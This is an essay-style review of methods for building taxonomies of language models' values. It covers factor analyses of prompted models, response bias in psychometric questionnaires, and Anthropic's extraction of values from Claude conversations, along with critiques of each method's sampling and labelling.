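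Kaleido also handles phrases better than a dictionary search. The vocabulary includes "work-life balance" and "public benefit", which a search for single words would have missed. But Kaleido can identify only what it learned to identify from GPT-4. When Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 Americans about a sample of GPT-4's labels, the respondents agreed with 81 percent of them on average, and said 30 percent of the time that a perspective was missing. Many did not specify which, so the true gap is uncertain, but probably larger than 0.35 percent.

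Frequency has replaced judges' votes as the criterion for selecting words. It is more consistent, but it depends on the questions and on how Kaleido assigns labels, as well as on the models.

The new method had a better case for fixing response bias than for fixing any other fault, but it probably does not remove that bias. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that social desirability and fixed response patterns distort models' answers to questionnaires. Analysing models' advice avoids asking them to rate themselves, but training that leads a model to choose the approved answer on a questionnaire will presumably also lead it to give approved advice. The method also replaces the bias of 693 self-raters with that of one scorer. *Value Portrait*, which proposes a different test of models' values, objects that existing methods identify the values someone perceives in a text without collecting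 assessments from people who hold those values.

The pipeline is adaptable in that another team could run it on new text at any time, but Kaleido and ValueLlama would still apply what they had learned by 2024, so a value that became important later might get an old name or none. Ye and colleagues have demonstrated the method on only one kind of respondent and only in English. They name this as a limitation and plan to extend the method to others.

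The five factors also come from models that are now several generations old. The newest of the 33 date from the time of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, and 24 had 13 billion parameters or fewer. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication with newer models or in another language.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), a much larger study, returns to Schwartz's ten values. It covers 106 models and about 31.8 million queries. It asks each model questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, in 625 different contexts, and converts the probabilities of the possible answers into scores on the ten values. The results can show how those scores vary with the model and the context, but not whether the five factors would appear again, because every answer is scored using Schwartz's categories.

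## 2023 to 2026: whether language models can serve as respondents

Factor analysis works only if the respondents differ, because a word that everyone rates alike cannot correlate with any other. Language models differ less than people do, because developers train most of them on similar text for much the same purpose. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to add variation.

Researchers who use language models as respondents have to decide what counts as one respondent. Some studies treat each model as one individual, and others treat it as a population from which each run or prompt draws a different member. This choice can change the taxonomy, because two values can correlate one way across models and another way across prompts to the same model.

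### Changing the sampling settings

Biedma and colleagues obtained 525 respondents by running their models with different temperature and top-p settings. These settings don't change which answers are most likely, so differences between runs of one model are largely due to chance.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. At temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, the answers to most items did not vary at all, which ruled out a factor analysis. They then fixed the answer to the first question and kept the model's earlier answers in the context while it answered the other 59. This produced enough variation to analyse, but Llama 2's answers formed two components instead of five. The variation presumably came from the model staying consistent with an arbitrary first answer.

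Those models are now old, but Rozen and colleagues later found similarly little variation in six other models given a values questionnaire with no further instructions.

ValueLex collected lists of words from language models. Such lists vary more between runs than choices on a fixed scale do, but listing "honesty" in one run and "fairness" in the next does not mean that a model's priorities have changed.

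### Telling the model what to desire

Ye and colleagues doubted that sampling settings were enough, so they relied on their 21 prompts instead. The neutral prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." Each of the other 20 names a desire, such as having an exciting life or obeying all rules and laws.

Ye and colleagues took the 20 descriptions from Rozen and colleagues, who had taken them from a scale that measures Schwartz's refined list of values. Nineteen correspond to his nineteen values, and the other concerns animal welfare. Of the 693 rows in the table, 627 therefore come from a model instructed to pursue one of Schwartz's values. Ye and colleagues wanted to replace his system with one suited to models, but his theory helped shape the data they used to derive the replacement.

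Respondents differ most on the values that the prompts name. Stimulation has a prompt, and so do security, conformity and tradition, which lie opposite it on Schwartz's circle. It is therefore unsurprising that a Risk-Taking factor emerged, with boldness at one end and safety and stability at the other. No prompt tells a model to be logical or accurate. This may be one reason that Rationality ended up with only four values, and it makes Rationality the factor that the prompts are least able to explain.

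Ye and colleagues defend the prompts by arguing that they cover the range of values as fully as possible and that they resemble real use, since developers often assign roles to models in public products.

The argument about coverage is reasonable because the prompts reduce restriction of range, though they cover only the range of values as Schwartz defines it. The argument about real use is weaker. Companies may well tell a model to act as a patient tutor, but few would tell it to desire "taking advantage of every opportunity to enjoy life's pleasures".

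### How prompts can reverse a correlation

Combining models and prompts in one table can produce a correlation that holds neither across models nor across prompts. Suppose boldness and prudence correlate +0.5 across models, because some models write more approvingly than others about nearly everything. The two could still correlate −0.8 across prompts, because a prompt about excitement raises boldness and lowers prudence, while a prompt about safety does the opposite.

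If each score is just the sum of a model's effect and a prompt's effect, and prompts account for the same share p of the variance in both values, the pooled correlation is

r = (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (−0.8)

With p at 80 percent, this gives 0.1 − 0.64 = −0.54.

| Share of variance from prompts | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.24 |
| 40% | −0.02 |
| 60% | −0.28 |
| 80% | −0.54 |

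A researcher who saw only the −0.54 would conclude that bolder models tend to be less prudent, when in this example they tend to be more prudent. The sign changes once prompts account for about 38 percent of the variance. Ye and colleagues don't report that share for their data.

They could find out from their existing scores by averaging each model's scores over the 21 prompts and calculating correlations across the 33 models, then averaging each prompt's scores over the 33 models and calculating correlations across the 21 prompts. If Risk-Taking opposes Rule-Following across models, the opposition describes how models differ, but if it appears only across prompts, it reflects what the models were asked to do.

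Subtracting each prompt's average from the original table would not fully remove the prompts' effect, because some models follow instructions more closely than others. A very compliant model would still score above average on boldness after a prompt about excitement and below average after one about safety.

Thirty-three models are too few for a PCA of 123 values, but they would show roughly how the five factor scores are related. A full test would need many more models, all given the neutral prompt, which is feasible because *Do LLMs Have Values?* covered 106.

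### Why naming one value produces a circle

Rozen and colleagues compared several ways of prompting language models to act as respondents. Some prompts named a value, while others gave a surname with a title, an age, gender, occupation and hobby, or a short persona that the model had written itself. They gave six models a 57-item questionnaire measuring Schwartz's nineteen values, 300 times with each kind of prompt at each of two temperatures.

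For each condition, the researchers mapped the correlations between values, rotated the map to match one based on data from 53,472 people, and added up the squared distances between corresponding points. A total of 0 would mean identical maps. These results are for a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | No addition | Surname | Demographic details | Written persona | Named value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
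| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Naming a value in the prompt produced the most human-like map, or tied for it, in every model but one. With nothing added to the prompt, the models resembled people much less. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, though people rank it 16th, and ranked caring for people close to oneself 18th, though people rank it first.

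The prompts also change the scores of values they don't name. Values close to the named one on Schwartz's circle also score high, and scores fall steadily with distance from it. In five of the six models, the pattern resembled a cosine wave.

Such a wave is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose a prompt adds 1 to the named value, 0 to values a quarter of the way round and −1 to the opposite value, following a cosine in between. If the prompts are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between two values at an angle d from each other is

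r = cos(d)

Neighbouring values then correlate positively, and opposite values correlate at −1. A PCA finds exactly two components, however many values the questionnaire contains. Models could produce this pattern knowing only how human values are related, which they could have learned from text.

Rozen and colleagues also infer such knowledge from the result, and it makes the prompts useful for their purpose, which is to simulate a varied human population. Ye and colleagues call the same prompts validated, but the validation showed that the prompts make models' value correlations resemble people's, which makes them a poor starting point for studying how models' own values are structured.

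Surnames and demographic details might be better, since they create variation without naming any value, and they produced fairly human-like maps with the two Gemma models. But models can exaggerate group differences. *Value Portrait* found that GPT-4o greatly overstated how much men and women differ on conformity and tradition, and how much left-wing and right-wing people differ in their values.

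### Values with and without a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* suggests that a value prompt works only partly by strengthening a tendency the model already has, since the directions it found in a model's activations with and without a prompt overlap but are not the same. If strengthening were the only effect, prompted respondents might still show how the model's own values are related.

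To test the directions, the researchers added them to the model's activations while it answered Schwartz's questionnaire. The prompted direction raised the score for the target value by an average of 2.21 points on the 6-point scale, and by 1.62 after they removed what it shared with the unprompted direction. Removing the shared part from the unprompted direction reduced its effect from 1.74 points to 0.47. Much of a prompt's effect thus seems to come from something other than the model's usual way of expressing the value.

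Part of what prompting adds is a general tendency to follow instructions. Subtracting the unprompted direction from the prompted one left a similar remainder for all ten values, and the average remainder accounted for 48 to 68 percent of the variance among them. Adding this average to the activations also made models better at following some instructions unrelated to values, such as which gender to use in a translation. Differences between prompted models may therefore partly reflect how well they follow instructions.

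Prompts also change the wording of answers. When the researchers pushed a model along the prompted direction for achievement, its answers often contained "achievement", "growth" and "goals". When they pushed it along the unprompted direction, common words included "work" and "project". A program that scores values in text will probably detect the first kind of answer more easily, so prompted respondents may appear to have clearer values than unprompted ones.

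These experiments mainly used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers checked their conclusions on a few larger ones, up to 32 billion, but much larger models could behave differently.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Even when models differ, they may not differ in the trait or value a study intends to measure. Sühr and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The models often agreed both with items describing a trait and with items describing its opposite, such as being extraverted and being introverted.

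They measured this agreement bias by reversing the scores on the opposite items and subtracting their average from the average for the other items. The result should be near 0, as it was for people. It was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, where someone who always agreed strongly would get 4. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89 percent of people but not significantly different from the human distribution.

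They also tested for measurement invariance, which means that answers relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed specifically for AI, argues that without invariance, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models and people, if models have a personality at all.

Sühr and colleagues gave each model 100 personas and analysed its answers to the 60-item questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the five clear groups of items found in people's answers. Cronbach's alpha was 0.90 or higher for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people, but alpha can be high even when the expected structure does not fit. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower parts, as the questionnaire does, the average CFI for people rose from 0.79 to 0.90, while GPT-4's fell from 0.78 to 0.55 or lower.

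A taxonomy derived from models requires invariance among the models, though not between models and people. If a high score for boldness means something different for GPT-4 than for a model with half a billion parameters, or something different with a prompt about excitement than without it, correlations across the whole table have no clear meaning.

### The same test on models of 2026

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, repeated this kind of test on 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude and Grok 4.2. They used no personas and set the temperature to 0, so each model supplied one row of data.

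They separated a respondent's trait from response bias, the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. For example, a hypothetical model might average 4.2 out of 5 on statements such as "I worry about things" and 3.8 on statements such as "I keep my cool", both above the scale's midpoint of 3.

Trait = 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2

Bias = (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0

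The model would look anxious on the worry items alone, with a score of 4.2, and relaxed on the calm items alone, with a reversed score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. The trait estimate is close to the midpoint, and most of the apparent personality is bias. The agreement bias in the 2023 study is exactly twice as large on a 5-point scale.

Across respondents, traits push the averages for opposite items apart and response bias moves them together. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages, the share of the variation due to bias is

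π = (1 + ρ)/2

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 20,993 | 56 |
| Correlation between opposite items | −0.82 to −0.69 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Share of variation due to bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |

Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations remained positive when these models were excluded. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their bias was about as small as the typical person's. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so the bias is hard to attribute to a general eagerness to please.

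Meyer and colleagues then examined 29 scales and tasks measuring personality and attitudes to risk. When nearly all the items on a scale were worded in the same direction, the models' answers were internally consistent, with alphas between 0.85 and 0.96. When half the items were reversed, this consistency disappeared. The correlation between the share of reversed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

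The study did not test values, and value questionnaires usually have few or no reversed items. Centering would remove a bias that raises all of a model's ratings equally, but it would also introduce the artificial negative correlations described earlier. The results also support Ye and colleagues' decision to analyse free text instead of ratings, since a model that writes advice cannot favour one end of a rating scale.

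But using text does not rule out a general habit of approval, which may lie behind Social Responsibility, since all 43 of its values load in the same direction. Risk-Taking is harder to explain this way, because five of its 24 values, including safety and stability, load in the opposite direction. But it is the factor most easily explained by the value prompts, so neither of the two largest factors clearly reflects a difference in the models' own values.

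### Consistency and realistic questions

Ye and colleagues offer some evidence that models' value profiles are stable. They measured 17 models on the five factors with the neutral prompt, once from answers to questions based on psychological tests and once from answers to a set of safety tests. Each model's two profiles correlated 0.87 on average. Most of the correlations were above 0.9, but one version of Mistral had a correlation of only 0.19.

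Each correlation is calculated from only five scores. If nearly all models score high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-Taking, one model's profile will also correlate strongly with another's. To show that the profiles distinguish between models, the researchers would need to compare the 0.87 with the average correlation between different models' profiles.

*Value Portrait* tries to make the questions more like real use. Its developers selected 104 requests from conversations with models, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. They recruited 681 people to rate how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with an average of 46 people rating each answer. The raters also completed one of Schwartz's questionnaires. An answer became an item for a value if its ratings correlated above 0.3 or below −0.3 with people's scores on that value.

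This procedure avoids guessing which value a text expresses, and such guesses seem unreliable. When the team asked GPT-4o for answers that expressed particular values, only 11.25 percent passed this test for the intended value. But the test is noisy. Of the 5,200 correlations between the 520 answers and ten values, 549 passed. With 46 raters per correlation, about 220 would pass by chance even if no answer were related to any value.

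Forty-four models then rated the same answers. They generally favoured benevolence, security and self-direction, and gave less weight to tradition, power and achievement. The team used six versions of the instructions and reversed the order of the options in three of them, which should reduce some response bias.

The items are realistic, but the link between each answer and a value comes from people's responses and may not hold for models. Someone who values security may rate a piece of advice highly because it is cautious, while a model may give it the same rating because it is polite and well organised. The models also rate their own thoughts, a kind of self-report that Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid.

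### How many independent respondents?

The 693 rows of the 2025 study, which combine 33 models with 21 prompts, contain far less independent information than 693 people would provide. If every score were the sum of a model effect and a prompt effect, 33 + 21 − 1 = 53 numbers would determine all 693 scores for a value. Real scores also contain noise and effects specific to one model-prompt pair, so they contain more information than this, but a correlation that comes mainly from the prompts is still based on only 21 prompts.

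Even the 33 models are not independent, since 23 of them fall into four related groups. Seven are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes, five are OpenAI models and four belong to the Llama 3 series. Another seven (one Llama 2 model, four versions of Tulu 2 and two of Vicuna) started from pretrained Llama 2 models. If the Qwen models share a response tendency that their developer trained into them, it will count seven times.

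Models from different companies also have much in common, because their pretraining text overlaps and some developers train on the output of other models. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, is another respondent in the table. Human respondents share books and schooling too, but they do not start out as copies of one another.

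Ye and colleagues also had too few rows by their own standard of at least five per value. They derived the factors from half the table, which has about 346 rows, but 123 values require 615. They made up the difference by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows at random so that some appear more than once. Repeating rows adds no new respondents and can make the results look more precise than they are.

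Meyer and colleagues likewise count different sizes of a model as separate respondents, because they consider each a distinct trained system. Their main result would hold under a stricter count. If the 56 models counted as only 19 independent respondents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the lowest correlation, 0.61, would run from about 0.22 to 0.83, still far from the negative correlations found in people.

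The five-factor structure needs a stricter test than randomly splitting the rows. Researchers could derive the factors from some model families and test them on others, and do the same with the prompts. If the factors recurred in the held-out families and prompts, they would be much harder to attribute to a shared ancestor or to Schwartz's list.

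## 2025 to 2026: value vocabularies extracted from real conversations

Researchers who choose the questions that models answer also influence which values turn up. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, avoided this by collecting values from conversations that its users had started.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) count as a value any normative consideration (one about what is good or what someone should do) that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective inquiry. They infer values from the responses and don't claim that the model holds them. The definition is broad enough to include "clarity", which many people would call a quality of good writing rather than a value.

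### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 labels

The team took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91 percent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. The filter was lenient and, in a demonstration on public conversations, let through a request to shorten a product listing's title.

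No researcher read the conversations. Models extracted features from them while leaving out private details, and the system then dropped any feature found in only one or a few conversations. This protects users but also removes the rarest values. The researchers received totals instead of the table that a factor analysis normally starts from, with one row per conversation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prompted to extract values by looking for places where the assistant supported the user's values, showed values through its own choices, raised considerations the user had not mentioned, or redirected a request. It had to sum up each value in one to four words, or write "none" if it found none. It was to list users' values only if they had stated them explicitly.

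This produced 3,307 AI values and 2,483 human values. The table shows the most common ones, with the percentage of conversations in which each appeared. The middle column comes from a variant of the prompt that limited extraction to values the assistant had stated and excluded ordinary politeness and professionalism.

| AI values | AI values, stated only | Human values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 23.4 | Thoroughness 4.0 | Authenticity 3.8 |
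| Professionalism 22.9 | Transparency 3.7 | Efficiency 2.6 |
| Transparency 17.4 | Clarity 3.1 | Clarity 2.2 |
| Clarity 16.6 | Intellectual honesty 2.6 | Professionalism 1.5 |
| Thoroughness 14.3 | Helpfulness 2.5 | Directness 1.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude's values are concentrated on a few service-oriented ones, while people's are more diverse. But they counted implied values for Claude and only stated values for users. The difference in concentration largely disappears in the middle column, which is a fairer comparison with the human values.

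Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged that the extracted AI values matched human judgement in all but one conversation (98.8 percent). Each reviewer thought of suitable values and then checked whether the extractor's list covered them, which is an easier test than comparing that list with one a reviewer wrote independently. The team acknowledges as a limitation that it did not measure agreement between reviewers.

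### The extractor's words

In one of the public conversations, a user asks a model to prove that Islam forbids currency trading. The model answers that scholars disagree and recommends consulting a scholar. The extractor lists "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise", but none of these phrases occurs in the model's answers.

The lexical hypothesis is about words that speakers keep because they need them. The conversations reflect real needs, since people brought their own problems to the model, but the extractor generated the labels, as Kaleido did in the 2025 study by Ye and colleagues. A label such as "architectural clarity" shows that Claude could describe a response that way, but it doesn't show that any community of speakers needed the term.

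The extractor also belonged to the same family as the models it described. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, which its training emphasises. They could not settle whether a model that writes a prayer at a user's request shows "religious devotion". The content of the prayer depends on that value, so the case fits their definition, but the value may be only the user's.

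### Five categories by request

The study follows the classical procedure for part of the way.

| Step | Classical lexical study | *Values in the Wild* |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the terms | Read a dictionary | Have Claude label conversations |
| Refine the list | Judges exclude words | The privacy rule drops rare labels |
| Collect ratings | People rate every word | No ratings |
| Extract dimensions | Analyse how ratings covary | Cluster the labels by meaning |

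To build the hierarchy, a program turned the labels into embeddings and grouped them with k-means. Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed broader categories for each group, removed duplicates, assigned every label to a category, and then renamed the categories to fit their contents. The program repeated these steps at each level, and the researchers rewrote names that were unclear or inaccurate. This reduced the 3,307 values to 266 categories, then 26, and finally five: Practical (31.4 percent of all mentions), Epistemic (22.2), Social (21.4), Protective (13.9) and Personal (11.1).

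The researchers told the program to produce five top categories, so the number is not a finding. The hierarchy is useful for looking up values, but it can't show which values appear together in the responses. "Patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" are in the same cluster because they have similar meanings, although a response about medical consent may have little else in common with one about managing engineers.

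Huang and colleagues also report that all of Schwartz's and Rokeach's values seem to have an equivalent in the taxonomy, which is unsurprising given that it has 3,307 labels.

### Grouping the same values by covariation

A follow-up study from July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, makes it possible to compare the hierarchy with a structure based on covariation. The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in each of 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three newer models and 20 languages. Checking for every value avoids a weakness of free lists, in which a model that has named one value may omit its synonyms. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values, then reduced the labels to four axes based on which values occurred together.

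| Value | Category in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Practical | With rigor and accuracy, opposite warmth |
| Results orientation | Practical | With optimization, opposite honesty |
| Critical thinking | Epistemic | With nuance and user empowerment, opposite brevity |
| Conciseness (2025) or brevity (2026) | Epistemic | With compliance and accommodation, opposite depth |

The hierarchy groups critical thinking with conciseness because both concern how to handle information. In the conversations they tend not to occur together, since an answer that weighs several considerations is seldom short. Efficiency occurs more often with rigor and accuracy, which the hierarchy would class as epistemic, than with the other practical values.

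The word "opposite" needs some caution. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, more warmth tended to come with less rigor, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

The four axes account for only about 15 percent of the variation that remained after the controls. If the 339 labels were unrelated and each counted equally, four axes would account for little more than 1 percent, so the pattern is probably real. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned all the labels, so some of the covariation may come from how it labels, as with ValueLlama.

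The rows are also conversations, not respondents. As with the three voice assistants, at most two dimensions can separate three models, so the four axes must mostly describe differences between conversations. The models' average positions were all within a quarter of a standard deviation of the overall mean.

### Values that depend on the task and the user

In the 2025 study, the values in Claude's responses changed greatly with the task. "Healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, "historical accuracy" of questions about controversial events, and "human agency" of discussions about the ethics of technology. The researchers measured these links with adjusted residuals, which compare how often a value and a task occur together (O) with how often they would by chance (E):

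r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here p is the share of conversations that contain the value, and q is the share that involve the task. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations concern relationships, 50 contain "healthy boundaries", and 20 do both. Chance alone would give 5 conversations that do both, so the residual is 15 / √(5 × 0.95 × 0.9) = 7.3, well above the study's threshold of 4.33.

Ten times as many conversations in the same proportions would give a residual of 22.9, but the link would be no stronger. The study's residual of 24.55 for "historical accuracy" therefore shows that the link is not due to chance, but is little guide to how strong it is.

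Claude expressed "authenticity" in 6.0 percent of conversations. The published figures imply that it did so in about 43 percent of those in which the user had expressed authenticity, and in under 5 percent of the rest. Claude thus often repeated the user's value. The same value appeared on both sides in about 20 percent of conversations in which Claude supported the user's values, but in only 1.2 percent of those in which it strongly resisted them. For example, users who expressed "deception" mostly wanted help getting around the model's restrictions, and Claude typically responded with "ethical integrity" and "harm prevention".

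A fixed taxonomy reduces all this to one frequency per value. It would show that authenticity is moderately common, but not that its frequency depends heavily on what the user says. It also would not show that "creative freedom" tends to meet either strong support or resistance, presumably depending on what the user wants to create.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a few values, such as transparency and helpfulness, remain stable across situations, as Schwartz's definition of a value requires. Transparency was the most stable across tasks, but only relative to the other values, since the standard deviation of its frequency was still 1.23 times the mean.

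Differences between models can also come from what their users ask for. Claude 3 Opus expressed "academic rigor" more often than the Sonnet models, but its users' most common request was for academic papers. In software development, "helpfulness" ranked first for every model compared. Some differences remained when the task was similar. In creative writing, "authenticity" ranked first for Opus and "professionalism" for the others.

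### Vocabularies from other teams

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied a similar procedure to 5,728 dilemmas posted on Reddit. They had GPT-4o name the main value behind each of a dilemma's two options, which yielded 2,288 distinct values. They then clustered these values with a version of Anthropic's algorithm, asking for four top-level categories instead of five.

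The resulting categories were Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. They resemble Schwartz's four broad groups much more than Anthropic's five categories, and none is epistemic. People deciding whether to change jobs or end a friendship may care less about logical coherence than an assistant's users do. But GPT-4o also proposed the category names, and it may have drawn on Schwartz's theory, as GPT-4 may have when it named the ValueLex dimensions.

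To check the grouping, two people sorted a sample of 458 values into the four categories. They agreed with each other on 92.4 percent of the values, and the algorithm matched them on 96.7 percent of those. This confirms only that the grouping makes sense as a classification of meanings.

Unlike lists of values, the dilemmas show which values conflict, because two values occur together in this study when they support rival options. In career advice, for example, security often conflicted with growth. Chen and colleagues then had three models choose between the options, and all three favoured growth over benevolence.

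Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied the values that vision-language models, which take both images and text, attribute to people in pictures. They collected 4.8 million responses using images that show the same person in different religious, national or economic settings.

The researchers compared the words the models chose freely with an existing dictionary of stereotypes, which classifies words by warmth and competence. This comparison can show that a model uses more warmth-related words in one setting than in another, but it can't assess words missing from the dictionary. Psychologists also validated the dictionary for stereotypes, not for values.

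The researchers also had GPT-5.4 assign the values unique to each setting to six moral foundations. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, produced relatively more values related to care for a church, and more related to loyalty and sanctity for a Hindu temple or Shinto shrine. Another model, Molmo, showed almost no such differences when given the same pictures.

### Do different extractors produce the same list?

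No published study appears to have run two free extractors on the same conversations and compared their vocabularies. The available evidence suggests the vocabularies would differ considerably.

The instructions alone make a large difference to which values are extracted. In the 2025 study, "professionalism" fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent of conversations when the prompt limited extraction to stated values. In *VAL-Bench* (2025), GPT-4.1 extracts up to five values, with instructions to include any that are "morally good or practically helpful". An extractor with that instruction seems less likely to report "dominance" or "amorality", two of the rare labels in *Values in the Wild*.

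Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used Anthropic's prompt with a small Mistral model instead of Claude. They applied it to existing training datasets of paired answers and selected 15 of the resulting values. Three annotators then checked 100 examples of each value. For each example, they saw the extracted value among three distractors and could choose any number of the four.

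On average, at least one annotator chose the extracted value 77 percent of the time. The figure was 99 percent for violence but only 38 percent for empathy, the most frequent of the 15 values. Arora and colleagues think people overlook empathy because they expect it from every assistant. For 46 percent of the examples, the three annotators had no label in common, so human judgement is not a firm standard either. The check also could not reveal values that Mistral had missed.

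Models can disagree even when they rate the same fixed list of values. In *Value Faces* (2026), 12 models rated how strongly a person expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in 245 conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, pairs of models differed by 0.84 points on average, only slightly less than the 0.89 expected if they chose at random among 3, 4 and 5. The average covers a third of the possible comparisons, presumably because models could answer that a conversation contained no evidence about a value. If so, it leaves out disagreements about whether the value was present.

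*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) avoids the problem of differing vocabularies by turning Anthropic's open vocabulary into a fixed list. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose labels from a middle level of the taxonomy, so it could use the same labels as Claude without having proposed them itself. The paper warns that these values come from conversations with one family of models.

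In a direct test, researchers would have to match synonyms before comparing lists of values. For the same response, one extractor might write "clarity, efficiency" and another "conciseness, directness", which share no words but express nearly the same judgement. The result would depend on how broadly the researchers defined a match.

They would also need to run each extractor more than once. Howard and colleagues measured how much a model's value words changed between settings, and LLaVA-v1.6 seemed the most sensitive in most comparisons. But its value words changed at least 98 percent as much when the setting stayed the same. A difference between two extractors is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than the differences between repeated runs of each one.

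Independent teams could run this test on public conversations. Claude.ai conversations are harder to use because outsiders can't read them. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot with outside groups. The researchers write questions about a sample of conversations, Claude answers them, and Anthropic groups the open-ended answers by similarity. Claude is still the only extractor, though.
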